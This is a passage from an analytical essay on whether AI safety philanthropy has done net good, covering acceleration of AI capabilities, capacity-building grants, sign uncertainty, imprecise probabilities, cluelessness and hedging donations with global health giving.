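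That figure depends on how quickly other companies would have moved. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so people shouldn't assume that a rival was about to fill every gap. The history of RLHF fits this view. According to a critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, no capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own version before ChatGPT. But researchers at Google and Meta were already asking for the resources to build large language models, so a delay of many years seems unlikely.

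A chatbot that arrives two years early also doesn't necessarily bring advanced AI forward by two years. If Christiano is right that slower labs would later have caught up quickly, part of any early acceleration would not last, and the formula should include only the part that does.

Ngo distrusts this argument because of how people used it. By his account, safety advocates picked whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that a shortage of some other input would limit progress later. As they found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, fewer inputs were left that could limit progress. The last one was computer chips, and AI now attracts enormous amounts of capital. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

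Ngo adds that several people who accepted the argument, including Christiano, now take seriously the idea that AI could soon improve itself through better software alone. Ngo doesn't expect this himself, but if it is right, a shortage of chips would not have held AI back much, and earlier progress would have brought the dangerous period closer. He shows that the argument is hard to reconcile with this idea, but he doesn't rule out that early progress had some offsetting effect, and he gives no estimate in months.

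### The dispute over capacity-building

In 2026 the argument moved to capacity-building grants, which pay for courses, fellowships, university groups and conferences that bring people into a field and help them find work there. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that this work is badly underrated. She works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

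One critic of such grants wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from capacity-building by people worried about human extinction. The critic was not sure that the labs should count, but thought that if they did, this work had probably been "strongly net negative to date".

A defender replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The same community had warned about AI for years, for visibly altruistic reasons, and was one of the few groups people turned to for guidance once AI became important. The defender thought this might outweigh all the acceleration from the three labs, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative. Another participant thought a world without the movement would have reached advanced AI only a little later, and with much less awareness of the danger.

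The demand for equal breadth is fair, and the formula shows what follows from it. Let s be the share of events that capacity-building caused. If s applies equally to the labs and to the safety field, the net change in risk is

s × (months of acceleration × risk added per month − risk removed)

The share affects the size of the result but not its sign, so critics cannot make the record negative, or defenders make it positive, just by attributing more to the movement. They have to argue about the terms inside the brackets.

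Charitable donors probably caused a smaller share of the acceleration than of the risk reduction. DeepMind and Anthropic began with private investment, and the 2017 grant arrived after OpenAI had started, while donors paid for much of the independent safety field. Suppose the movement as a whole accelerated AI by 24 months, with each month adding 0.1 points of risk, and its safety work reduced risk by 1 point. If donors caused 10% of the acceleration and half of the reduction, they added 0.24 points and removed 0.5, while the movement as a whole added 2.4 and removed 1. These numbers are invented, but they show that AI safety grants could have done net good even if the movement as a whole did net harm.

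### What would have existed anyway?

The best data on the benefits of this funding come from Coefficient Giving itself. In 2023 its staff surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked each to list the four biggest influences on their career. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one programme or organization that her team was funding. University groups were the most common answer (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

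Bergal warns that the sample was not representative. The staff found some respondents through the organizations they were evaluating, and respondents knew who was asking. Most of the influences date from 2020 to 2022. Even a perfect sample of this kind would leave out people who took a course and then did something else.

The survey also measures influence rather than benefit. Its respondents included staff at AI labs. If a university group led someone to a job at OpenAI, the group gets credit in this survey for something that Ngo's history counts as harm. Two of Bergal's success stories are about people who now do safety research at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Whether their careers count for or against the programmes depends on the value of safety research inside a lab.

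The individual stories are more useful on what would have happened otherwise, because some of the people say so:

| Person | Programme | What they think it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn, founder of Apollo Research | MATS | Apollo would not exist |
| Julian Hazell, Coefficient Giving | A career grant and a fellowship | They would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but much later |
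| Catherine Brewer, Coefficient Giving | People at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety | They took AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner |

Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is a strong example. Hobbhahn began safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, developed Apollo's research plan and met early colleagues at MATS, and started the organization with philanthropic money. The work had no obvious commercial buyer in 2023, so each of these steps depended on donors. Without them, someone else might have founded a similar group, but probably later.

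*AI safety undervalues founders* answers the objection that great founders succeed without help by noting that Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies, has produced some great ones. This is weak evidence, since the good founders who apply may have been likely to succeed anyway. The author's own experience is more relevant, because they credit a workshop in the winter of 2021–22 with making their later path much easier.

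In one analysis of MATS alumni, 49% were working on alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. In a more recent count, MATS found eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job.

A rough calculation suggests that even a much worse ratio could be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. Capabilities researchers then outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. This is a success only if the ratio is what matters, because capabilities research also grows by 5%. That could bring AI forward, which would count as a harm under the formula. The calculation also assumes that job titles accurately describe the work people do. One critic thinks much "alignment" work that makes today's models behave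 well is really capabilities work. If so, eight to one is far too favourable.

Donors' contribution to government policy is harder to establish. Defenders say AI safety institutes are more numerous and better staffed than they would have been without donors' support. They also point to groups such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. One sceptic doubted that any of this had changed much. Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and the sceptic thought world leaders might have started talking about AI after seeing chatbots, whatever the safety community did. In Australia, a charity had campaigned for a safety institute, but the government spoke mainly about deepfake pornography and jobs, so the sceptic doubted that fears of extinction had been decisive.

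The sceptic made a similar case about interpretability, research into what goes on inside AI models. Companies had reasons to fund it themselves, the sceptic argued, because customers don't want to buy systems that no one understands. A defender replied that the safety community had still sped it up, often by taking lower-paid or less glamorous jobs. That reply is plausible for interpretability, since Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah more or less started the branch that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. It is less plausible for the ordinary work of making chatbots reliable, because that work helps companies sell products.

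Funding METR, like funding Epoch AI, can count as both a good and a harm. A participant in the capacity-building dispute thought METR's founder was underestimating how much the organization's work speeds up AI. Nobody in the exchange gave a figure for the speedup.

Lab leaders' public warnings raise the same difficulty. One defender of the labs told a campaigner that campaigning would be far harder if the heads of leading AI companies had not acknowledged the risk. That is probably true, because a warning from someone who profits from AI is unusually credible. But those leaders have authority because they run the companies accelerating AI, so anyone who counts their warnings as a benefit must also count the acceleration.

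Donors can therefore most plausibly take credit for independent organizations and for careers that began outside the labs. These also have the weakest links to acceleration, so charitable funding, taken by itself, has probably done net good. The case is much weaker for anyone who thinks the research achieved nothing. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought most current alignment work was useless, as in any field, and that the real benefit came from helping people understand what is happening with AI. If neither the research nor this understanding had reduced the risk at all, any acceleration would make the total effect negative.

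### When faster AI counts as a benefit

The calculation so far counts every month of acceleration as a harm, which some people dispute. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that even a pause adopted by democratic vote might do significant harm if the AI it stopped would never have become dangerous and would have helped economic growth and medical research. People who hold this view worry mainly that AI safety funding will slow AI down.

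The formula can account for the benefits of faster AI by subtracting them from the expected harm of each month of acceleration. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the benefit is the number of lives saved. About 5 million people die each month, so if safe, advanced AI would prevent every death, the most optimistic assumption possible, bringing it forward by a month would save 5 million lives. If that month also adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is 0.1% of 8.2 billion people, or 8.2 million lives, and acceleration is still harmful on net. At 0.05 points, the expected loss is 4.1 million lives, and acceleration is beneficial. The break-even point is about 0.06 points.

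Anyone who also counts future generations will accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all those future lives and a short delay would not. Anyone who expects AI to prevent only a tenth of deaths will put the threshold at about 0.006 points. Two people can therefore agree that safety-minded staff brought AI forward by two years, and on the danger of each month, yet disagree about whether those staff did more good than harm.

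People also disagree about whether the labs' researchers would otherwise have done the same work somewhere less careful, such as Google or Meta. If they would have, some of the acceleration came with a reduction in risk that the critics leave out.

Ngo declines to say whether the overall effect has been good or bad. He writes that he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably do large-scale reasoning of that kind. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He wants people to explain in public what they got wrong, and he wants others to consider those explanations when deciding whom to fund.

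This is a reasonable response to a calculation with three unknown inputs, but it still partly depends on them. To say that safety researchers produced the opposite of what they intended, Ngo has to believe that they sped up capabilities more than they advanced alignment. His history supports the claim about capabilities well, but he says much less about how far alignment would have progressed without them.

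### Past harm and the next dollar

Even people who think the record is bad often say it is a poor guide to the effects of new grants. In 2018 very few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously. The safety community did little of the total capabilities work, but much of the work by people who were deliberately trying to build AGI or who saw how it might be built. Now the largest technology companies are all trying to build it, so one more recruit or idea makes less difference.

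This argument is very strong when applied to money. Christiano's critic thought that $200 billion to $500 billion went into AI in 2023, and a $30 million grant is between 0.006% and 0.015% of that. A safety grant of ordinary size can no longer speed up AI by adding to the money available.

It is weaker for ideas. One participant in the capacity-building dispute argued that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, and that they still ignore socially awkward possibilities such as AI that improves itself. In the participant's view, the people who take those possibilities seriously work out what comes next and everyone else follows, and this had helped Anthropic catch up with DeepMind and OpenAI from far behind.

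Ngo gives two current examples of alignment work that could have this effect. Some researchers are developing ways to grade tasks whose answers are hard to check. Labs could use these methods to train more capable models long before the methods are good enough to supervise superhuman ones. Other researchers are trying to automate alignment research, and an AI that can do that can probably do much capabilities research too. A grant for either kind of work could have a larger effect than its size suggests.

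Losing a month to acceleration may also do more harm now than in 2018, if AI is closer to becoming dangerous and more people are ready to use the time. Suppose a typical grant causes a hundredth as much acceleration as it would have then, but each lost month adds five times as much risk. The expected harm is still a twentieth of what it was. The reply about the next dollar holds in this case, but it would fail for a grant that removed a real bottleneck.

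Past harm is also evidence about the people who choose the grants. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a funder has poor judgement, in which case 60% of its grants do harm, and an 80% chance that its judgement is good, in which case 30% do. Before anyone sees a result, its next grant has a 36% chance of doing harm. One harmful grant raises that to 40%, and three in a row raise it to 50%. A donor should therefore lower their opinion of a funder only slightly after one bad outcome, but much more after a consistent pattern of them.

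The example assumes that the results are independent, but the results at the three labs were not. The same small group of people moved between the labs and shared the same arguments, so the labs' histories are closer to one failure than three. The results also came mostly from decisions by researchers and founders, and only partly from decisions by grantmakers.

The benefits of the next dollar may also differ from those of past funding. A commenter on Bergal's post expected that about half of the people who start in AI safety over the following year would never catch up with AI's research ability, and so favored moving money away from beginners. Others replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year, and that policy and communication depend less on research skill. If the commenter is right, training grants now reduce risk less than they used to, though they also cause less acceleration.

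The type of grant may matter more than the average effect. The defender who asked critics to count benefits broadly also thought some kinds of capacity-building were predictably very good and others predictably very bad, and was willing to forecast which. Their rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. A graduate who takes a safety job at a frontier lab may count against a programme by that test, but counts in its favour in MATS's eight-to-one figure.

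## Does doubt about the sign justify a cap?

Karnofsky thinks people who work on AI safety should have very little confidence that they are doing good. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked whether well-defined projects now had something like a 60% chance of helping, or still closer to 51%. Karnofsky said he tends to think the odds are "worse than 51/49", meaning even closer to 50/50. He expects people to keep overestimating how reliably good their work is, and the odds to drift back towards 50% as they learn of more considerations.

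He gets such low odds partly because he counts effects over billions of years. Alignment research might attract people to a method that fails when another would have worked. It might also leave humans in permanent control, with their present moral mistakes, when wiser minds would have done better. Nearly all policy work either concentrates or disperses power over AI, and either change makes some danger worse. Most other work on AI influences policy, so it has the same problem.

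Wiblin thought the odds were nearer 60/40 for work such as interpretability and security, judged over the next 20 to 50 years, though he expected most of it to make no difference either way. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds are more reasonable for narrower aims.

Despite all this, he thinks AI is probably the most important and highest-return cause to work on. Doubt about the sign only makes its lead smaller, so he no longer thinks AI is better by "orders and orders of magnitude". He would not give up an incredible opportunity in farm animal welfare or global poverty for mediocre AI work. He also recalls people saying it was crazy to work on GiveWell, which he co-founded, if you understood what was coming in AI. He thinks GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety.

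### What the odds do to expected value

Suppose a donor can spend their whole budget on AI safety, which will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, or on another cause that is certain to do 10 units of good. If AI safety were sure to help, it would be 100 times as good as the other cause. With a 51% chance of helping, its expected value is

0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20

which is only twice as good. At 50.5% the expected value is 10 and the two causes tie. Doubt about the sign can therefore wipe out nearly all of AI's advantage, much as Karnofsky describes, and still leave it ahead.

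Doubt about the sign does not produce a cap, though. This donor should still give everything to AI safety if the probability that it does good is above 50.5%, and nothing if it is below. A small change in that probability can cause the switch, because each percentage point changes the expected value of giving to AI safety by 20 units, twice the value of the other cause.

A narrower aim can be worth just as much. A bet with a 60% chance of gaining 100 units and a 40% chance of losing 100 also has an expected value of 20. A donor who cares only about the next few decades gives up most of the stakes but gets better odds.

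A donor should split their money if returns diminish. Suppose the stakes of AI grants fall steadily as the donor gives more, from 1,000 for the first dollar to zero for the last. If the grants have a 51% chance of helping, then once a share x of the budget has gone to AI, the next dollar is worth 20(1 − x), compared with 10 for the other cause. The two are equal at x = 50%, so the donor should give half the budget to each. This split yields 12.5 units, while spending everything on either cause yields 10.

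| Chance that AI grants help | Value of the first AI dollar | Best share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 10 | 0% |
| 51% | 20 | 50% |
| 52% | 40 | 75% |
| 55% | 100 | 90% |
| 60% | 200 | 95% |

This result does not depend on the possibility of harm. If the first dollar to AI safety were certain to do 20 units of good, and the value of each further dollar fell at the same rate, the donor would still stop at half.

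Doubt about the sign could also limit AI's share if the risk of harm grows with the budget, as one manager of the Long-Term Future Fund suggested. If the stakes stay at 1,000 but the chance of helping falls from 51% for the first dollar to 50% for the last, the next dollar is again worth 20(1 − x), and the donor again stops at half. But this limit comes from a shortage of good grants, and the donor should raise it whenever better grants appear, so it is not a cap in the relevant sense.

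Karnofsky agreed with Wiblin that doing far more of everything in AI safety would have better odds than any single project, because the noise averages out. But if each project has only a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm, averaging takes a very large number of projects. If they are independent and equally important, 1,000 projects have only about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm in total, and 10,000 have about a 98% chance. If each project had a 60% chance of doing good, 100 would do about as well as 10,000 do at 51%. More projects would be needed in each case if they share assumptions. Still, a donor who worries that their total effect could be negative has some reason to fund many different AI projects, which a tight cap would make harder.

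Doubt about the sign also makes it more valuable to investigate before giving. Suppose a review of the evidence is equally likely to move the donor's estimate from 51% up to 53% or down to 49%. At 53% the donor funds AI safety, with an expected value of 60, and at 49% they fund the other cause and get 10. The average is 35, compared with 20 without the review. A donor in this position might reasonably hold money back for a while, but a permanent cap would stop them from acting on what they learned.

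### When the odds themselves are uncertain

Nobody can estimate to within half a percentage point the chance that a grant helps. Suppose the donor can say only that the chance is between 45% and 60%. The expected value of giving everything to AI is then between −100 and 200. If the donor considers every probability from 45% to 60% equally likely, they can use the average, 52.5%, which gives an expected value of 50. With constant returns, they should still give everything to AI.

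Some philosophers think the donor should not take an average, because the evidence does not favour any particular weighting of the range. They represent the donor's beliefs by a set of probabilities, often called imprecise probabilities or imprecise credences. The donor then needs a rule for choosing when the best action depends on which probability in the set is used.

Let x be the share of the budget that goes to AI, with constant returns and the other cause still worth a certain 10. The expected total is

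- at 45%: −100x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 110x
- at 60%: 200x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 190x

A cautious donor might choose the share x with the best worst case. The worst case is 10 − 110x, which is highest when x = 0, so this donor gives nothing to AI safety.

Another donor might want to minimise regret, meaning the gap between what they achieve and the most they could have achieved had they known the true chance. At 45% the best choice would have been to give AI nothing and get 10, so the regret is 110x. At 60% it would have been to give AI everything and get 200, so the regret is 190(1 − x). Giving more to AI raises one regret and lowers the other, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

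110x = 190(1 − x), so x = 190 ÷ 300 ≈ 63%

The donor's maximum regret is then about 70, compared with 110 if they had given everything to AI and 190 if they had given it nothing.

This limit on AI's share comes from doubt about the sign and doesn't require diminishing returns. But it depends heavily on the ends of the range, which are guesses.

| Range for the chance of helping | AI's share, best worst case | AI's share, least regret |
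|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 0% | 48% |
| 45% to 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 45% to 60% | 0% | 63% |
| 49% to 60% | 0% | 86% |
| 51% to 60% | 100% | 100% |

Both rules also have odd consequences. If the range ran from 50.4% to 99%, the worst-case donor would still give nothing to AI, because at 50.4% it is worth only 8 units, compared with 10 for the other cause. They would give up a possible gain of 970 units over the other cause to avoid a possible loss of 2.

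The split recommended by the regret rule can change when the donor gains an option they don't use. Suppose a third cause becomes available that is worth 100 if AI's chance is 45% and −1,000 if it is 60%. The donor could now have got 100 in the first case, so the regret in that case rises to 90 + 110x. Setting this equal to the regret in the second case, 190(1 − x), gives x = 33%. Adding the third cause cuts AI's share almost in half, even though the donor still gives that cause nothing. It is hard to see why a cause that nobody should fund ought to matter this much.

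A donor can also take a position between optimism and pessimism. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a model in which a person gives weight α to the lowest expected value in the range and 1 − α to the highest. In the example, AI is then worth 200(1 − α) − 100α = 200 − 300α. This is more than 10 when α is below about 63%, so the donor gives everything to AI if α is below that level and nothing if it is above. Distrust of one's own probabilities therefore leads to a partial share under some rules but not others.

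### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a reason to think that some decisions call for imprecise probabilities. She begins with a case where precise probabilities are enough. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays many other people, which changes which children they conceive, and a descendant of one of those children could become a dictator. But walking past her could just as easily lead to a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel out in expected value, and someone deciding whether to help can ignore them.

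In the harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Outside funding for health care may also weaken people's demands on their own governments. These arguments rest on different reasons, so they do not cancel out the way the two imaginary dictators do.

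AI safety grants fit this description well. A course that brings people into the field might produce a researcher who prevents a disaster or the founder of the next frontier lab, and there is no common scale for weighing these possibilities.

Greaves notes that many donors respond to such doubts by giving something, in case it does a lot of good, but far less than they could, in case it is wasted or harmful. A donor with a cap does something similar, but Greaves describes this behavior without endorsing it. She also has in mind people who keep the rest of the money, whereas a donor with a cap gives it to other causes.

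She considers several rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities, and none of them favours a cap:

- **Liberal:** an option is allowed unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. With a range of 45% to 60%, AI's share can then be anything from 0% to 100%.
- **Restrictive:** an option is allowed only if no other option has a higher expected value under any probability in the set. No share passes this test, because 45% favours giving AI nothing and 60% favours giving it everything.
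- **Indeterminate:** if the probabilities disagree about whether an option is allowed, there is no fact about whether it is. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, but it gives the donor no instructions.

In the constant-returns example, every probability in the range favours one extreme or the other, except for 50.5%, where all shares are equally good.

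Cluelessness also makes it harder to call any alternative safe. Karnofsky said that if you judge bed nets by their effects on all future generations, the odds that they help are also very close to 50/50. If the other cause could be worth anything between −50 and 70, a donor who followed the worst-case rule would fund neither cause and keep the money, assuming that keeping it does no good or harm. Someone who moves money out of AI safety because its long-run effects are unpredictable therefore has to explain why the same worry does not apply to the cause that receives the money.

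Karnofsky sees one relevant difference between the fields: almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while in AI some group is usually trying to achieve the exact opposite of what you want. Short-run effects are therefore easier to judge in global health. A donor who looks only a few decades ahead has reason to be more confident about bed nets, but can also be more than 51% confident about AI safety.

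Greaves has doubts about her own argument. Deciding whether to take a job, have children or go to war also involves strong reasons on both sides with no clear way to weigh them. Most people accept that they must use their judgement, and she thinks that being paralysed by every such decision would be closer to an illness than to good reasoning. If judgement is good enough for those decisions, a donor may also be able to settle on a best guess about AI grants and maximise expected value. She calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. According to *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests this response is naive, because no precise probabilities can reasonably summarise everything that bears on the value of a donation to a malaria charity.

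### Unawareness

In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) makes the more radical argument that donors lack more than probabilities. He says they have never thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and can describe others only in terms too vague to judge how good or bad they would be. He calls this unawareness.

His argument has three premises. First, equal concern for everyone justifies preferring one action to another only if you have reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, able to weigh all the consequences, would find it better. Second, you have no such reason if you understand the consequences only very roughly. Third, no one understands the total consequences of their actions, across the whole future and perhaps beyond this universe, any better than that. He concludes that equal concern for everyone never justifies preferring one action to another. People can still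 follow other values, such as honesty and compassion.

DiGiovanni supports the last premise partly by noting how often people in effective altruism have found considerations that reverse their view of an action. He also models an AI safety project and finds that it does good under some reasonable assumptions and harm under others, with no principled way to weigh those assumptions against each other.

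If DiGiovanni is right, the argument for a cap fails along with the argument for funding AI safety. A donor would have no impartial reason to give AI safety 20% of their budget rather than none or all of it. He thinks the practical conclusion depends on which part of his argument someone rejects. Someone who believes they can set aside consequences they are clueless about should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who believes in making a best guess about all the consequences should look for the projects that do best by that guess, however strange the considerations. Someone who accepts most of the argument but thinks cautious steps are still justified might save their money until they understand more. None of these responses involves a fixed limit on AI safety's share.

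Critics have attacked each premise. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that if you do not know whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall, you should expect them to cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing this does not make them symmetrical, and that each newly discovered consequence should change your view of the ones still undiscovered. Ngo has objected that people are also unaware of many consequences in ordinary life, where they are presumably not clueless. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary life people understand the causes much better and have a record of success.

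The most important objection for a donor is Lewis's argument that people's judgements about which actions are better are at least slightly more accurate than chance. A 51% chance of helping is that kind of slight edge. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence of such an edge. People have shown some skill at near-term forecasting, but that skill may not extend to the far future, and the considerations they happen to notice may be a biased sample. When he made a similar point to Schmied about very remote effects, Schmied answered simply that people know more than that and can make some reasonable guesses.

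DiGiovanni's reply is strong against someone who claims to know that an AI safety grant will improve the next billion years, but weaker against a donor who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe in the next 30 years. That donor can check some predictions against events and learn from mistakes, as the critics of past grants have done. The donor may still be wrong, but has better grounds for a guess than DiGiovanni allows for guesses about a grant's total consequences.

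### Aversion to doing harm

A donor may also want a cap because they especially dislike the risk of their own money doing harm or achieving nothing. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion. They distinguish it from aversion to bad outcomes for the world as a whole, which may strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes but can also weaken it.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, compares how different attitudes to risk affect the estimated value of donations. It includes two kinds of projects to reduce existential risks (risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), but does not study AI safety separately. Risky projects have large expected benefits but a substantial chance of backfiring or having no effect, while the others are more cautious. The table shows some of the results, assuming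 that the benefits of preventing a catastrophe last for 10,000 to 100,000 years. Each score is roughly a power of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of value per $1,000, and −5 means worse than −100,000. Scores are best compared within a column.

| Use of the money | Expected value only | Averse to doing harm or no good | Wary of uncertain odds, mildly | Wary of uncertain odds, strongly | Averse to the worst states of the world |
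|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 | 4 |
| Cautious existential-risk project | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cautious project's score depends on what counts as making a difference. In the second column, a donation makes a difference only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, which is very unlikely for any one donation. A modest aversion to failure then rules out both projects. For instance, in this model, both are ruled out for anyone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain, even though a 1% chance has the same expected value. The two columns about uncertain odds count any reduction in the probability of a catastrophe as making a difference. By that standard, the cautious project does well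 even for a very wary donor.

A donor who accepts the second standard can respond to the risk of harm by choosing safer grants, without limiting the total. The study also leaves out diminishing returns and considers only small donations made at one time, so it shows which causes a cautious donor should favour, but not how a large funder should divide a budget. Rethink Priorities (2026) has since built a model for dividing a budget. It combines diminishing returns, the risk of backfiring and several moral views, so AI's share in it cannot be attributed to doubt about the sign alone.

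Suppose, as in the earlier example, that AI grants have a 51% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, while the other cause is certain to do 10 units of good. If the donor adds up the effects of all their giving and counts each unit of net harm as 5% worse than a unit of good is good, they should put about 1% of their budget into AI. At that share, the other cause does 9.9 units of good, just enough to offset the 9.9 units of harm that the AI grants could do. Giving more to AI would risk doing net harm.

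This is a true cap, because it comes only from the possibility of harm and leaves AI grants with positive expected value unfunded. But the best share jumps from 1% to 100% if the donor counts harm as less than about 2% worse. The calculation also treats all AI grants as one bet. If the grants were partly independent, the risk of a net loss would be smaller and the donor could fund more of them. Finally, the calculation assumes that benefits to one group can make up for harm to another, which someone with a strong moral objection to causing harm may well deny.

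Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with wanting the world to be better. Suppose that if a donor does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One action adds 10 in both cases, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 22. The second action is better for the world, because both actions give a 50% chance of 10, but the other possible result is 22 instead of 20. But a sufficiently risk-averse donor will choose the first, because it is certain to make a difference.

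The problem can be worse when several donors act this way. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe grant, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky grant, which saves either four lives or none. The risky grants are opposites, so exactly one will succeed. Two safe grants would save four lives and do some harm, while two risky grants would save four lives and do no harm. Both donors can see that two risky grants would be better, but their aversion to personal failure leads them to choose the safe ones. Something similar could happen in AI safety if donors back opposing approaches, such as centralising control of AI and spreading it more widely, and exactly one approach is bound to succeed.

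*Better difference-making views* proposes versions of this kind of risk aversion meant to avoid such problems. Most could favour risky bets on the long-term future even more than ordinary expected value does, so they may not help a donor who wants a cap.

Greaves and colleagues suspect many people who are averse to making no difference want their lives to have meaning. They do not claim this is wrong, and they allow that morality may involve more than making the world better. A donor may reasonably refuse a 49% chance of contributing to a disaster, even for a slightly larger chance of preventing one. But that refusal applies to the first risky grant as much as to the last, so it is a better reason to avoid such grants altogether than to limit them to a fifth of a budget.

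## Does giving to other causes hedge the risk?

According to step 4 of the argument for a cap, giving to other causes protects a donor whose AI safety grants do harm. It protects much better if those causes do more good in the situations where the grants do harm than if they do about the same good in any situation. An ice-cream seller who also stocks umbrellas has a hedge against rain, because umbrellas sell when ice cream doesn't. A seller who opens a bakery has only diversified, because bread sells about equally well in any weather. It still brings in some money during a wet summer, but no more than usual.

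The table uses the earlier example, in which AI grants have a 51% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. Bed nets are the other cause. The imaginary hedge does about as much good as bed nets on average, but only when AI grants do harm.

| Use of the budget | If AI grants help | If AI grants harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI grants | 1,000 | −1,000 | 20 |
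| All to bed nets | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half to AI grants, half to bed nets | 505 | −495 | 15 |
| All to the imaginary hedge | −960 | 1,020 | about 10 |
| Half to AI grants, half to the hedge | 20 | 10 | about 15 |

A donor who gives half their money to bed nets does some good whether their AI grants help or harm, but they still risk a net loss of 495 units. If they had left that half unspent, the loss would have been 500. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from making fewer AI grants, and the nets add only five units.

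Donating to bed nets is an even weaker hedge if the harm is human extinction. A child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, but only 15 if everyone dies in 15 years, so the donation loses three quarters of its benefit just when the donor needs it to offset the harm. But a harmful AI safety grant would usually raise the chance of extinction only slightly. Bed nets therefore do almost as much good on average whether the grant helps or harms, which means they diversify the donor's giving but don't hedge it.

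Health grants made later could be a weak hedge against AI that goes badly without killing everyone. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) notes that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world massively richer and reduce the need for such giving. A bed net bought in 2040 would then matter more if AI had gone badly. Nets bought now don't provide this hedge, because a better malaria treatment in the 2030s can't bring back a child who dies this year.

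### When bed nets can offset a loss

Donations for bed nets can offset the smaller harms an AI grant might do. Coefficient Giving believes that the little over $1 billion it had earlier given to GiveWell's recommendations saved more than 100,000 lives, or roughly one life per $10,000. If an AI grant raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the expected toll among the 8.2 billion people alive is 8.2 deaths, and saving as many people through health grants would cost about $82,000. If the grant raises the chance by one in ten million, the cost is $8.2 million.

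These calculations leave out future generations, and a donor who counts them could never afford to offset even the smaller risk. They also leave out the other disasters people worry about. *Rethinking the value of working on AI safety* warns that the work might perpetuate suffering on an astronomical scale, which no plausible number of bed nets would offset.

A donor may also want to be sure of having done some good. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor choosing between a bed-net charity and a deworming charity, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money cuts the chance of doing no net good to perhaps 25%, but it also lowers the expected good, because the donor thinks the bed nets are slightly better. The blog The Ethical Economist objects that such a donor puts their own satisfaction ahead of the expected good of the world.

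That objection is fair to someone who claims to care only about results, but it has less force against a donor who openly values having helped somebody. Still, the people saved by the nets are not the people harmed by an AI grant, and saving them doesn't make the grant less dangerous. A donor can also build a record of having helped people through a modest gift to global health, without a fixed limit on AI safety giving.

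### Is the sign of other giving clearer?

Alexander Berger made the best-known case for thinking so in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, the 2021 interview in which he relayed Nielsen's worry about the labs. Berger was glad that Open Philanthropy funded work on the long-term future, and he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of doing it. But he thought most of the recommendations from such work were either bland or hard to defend as robustly good. At the time, Open Philanthropy's long-term future team was spending well below its budget because it didn't know where to put the money.

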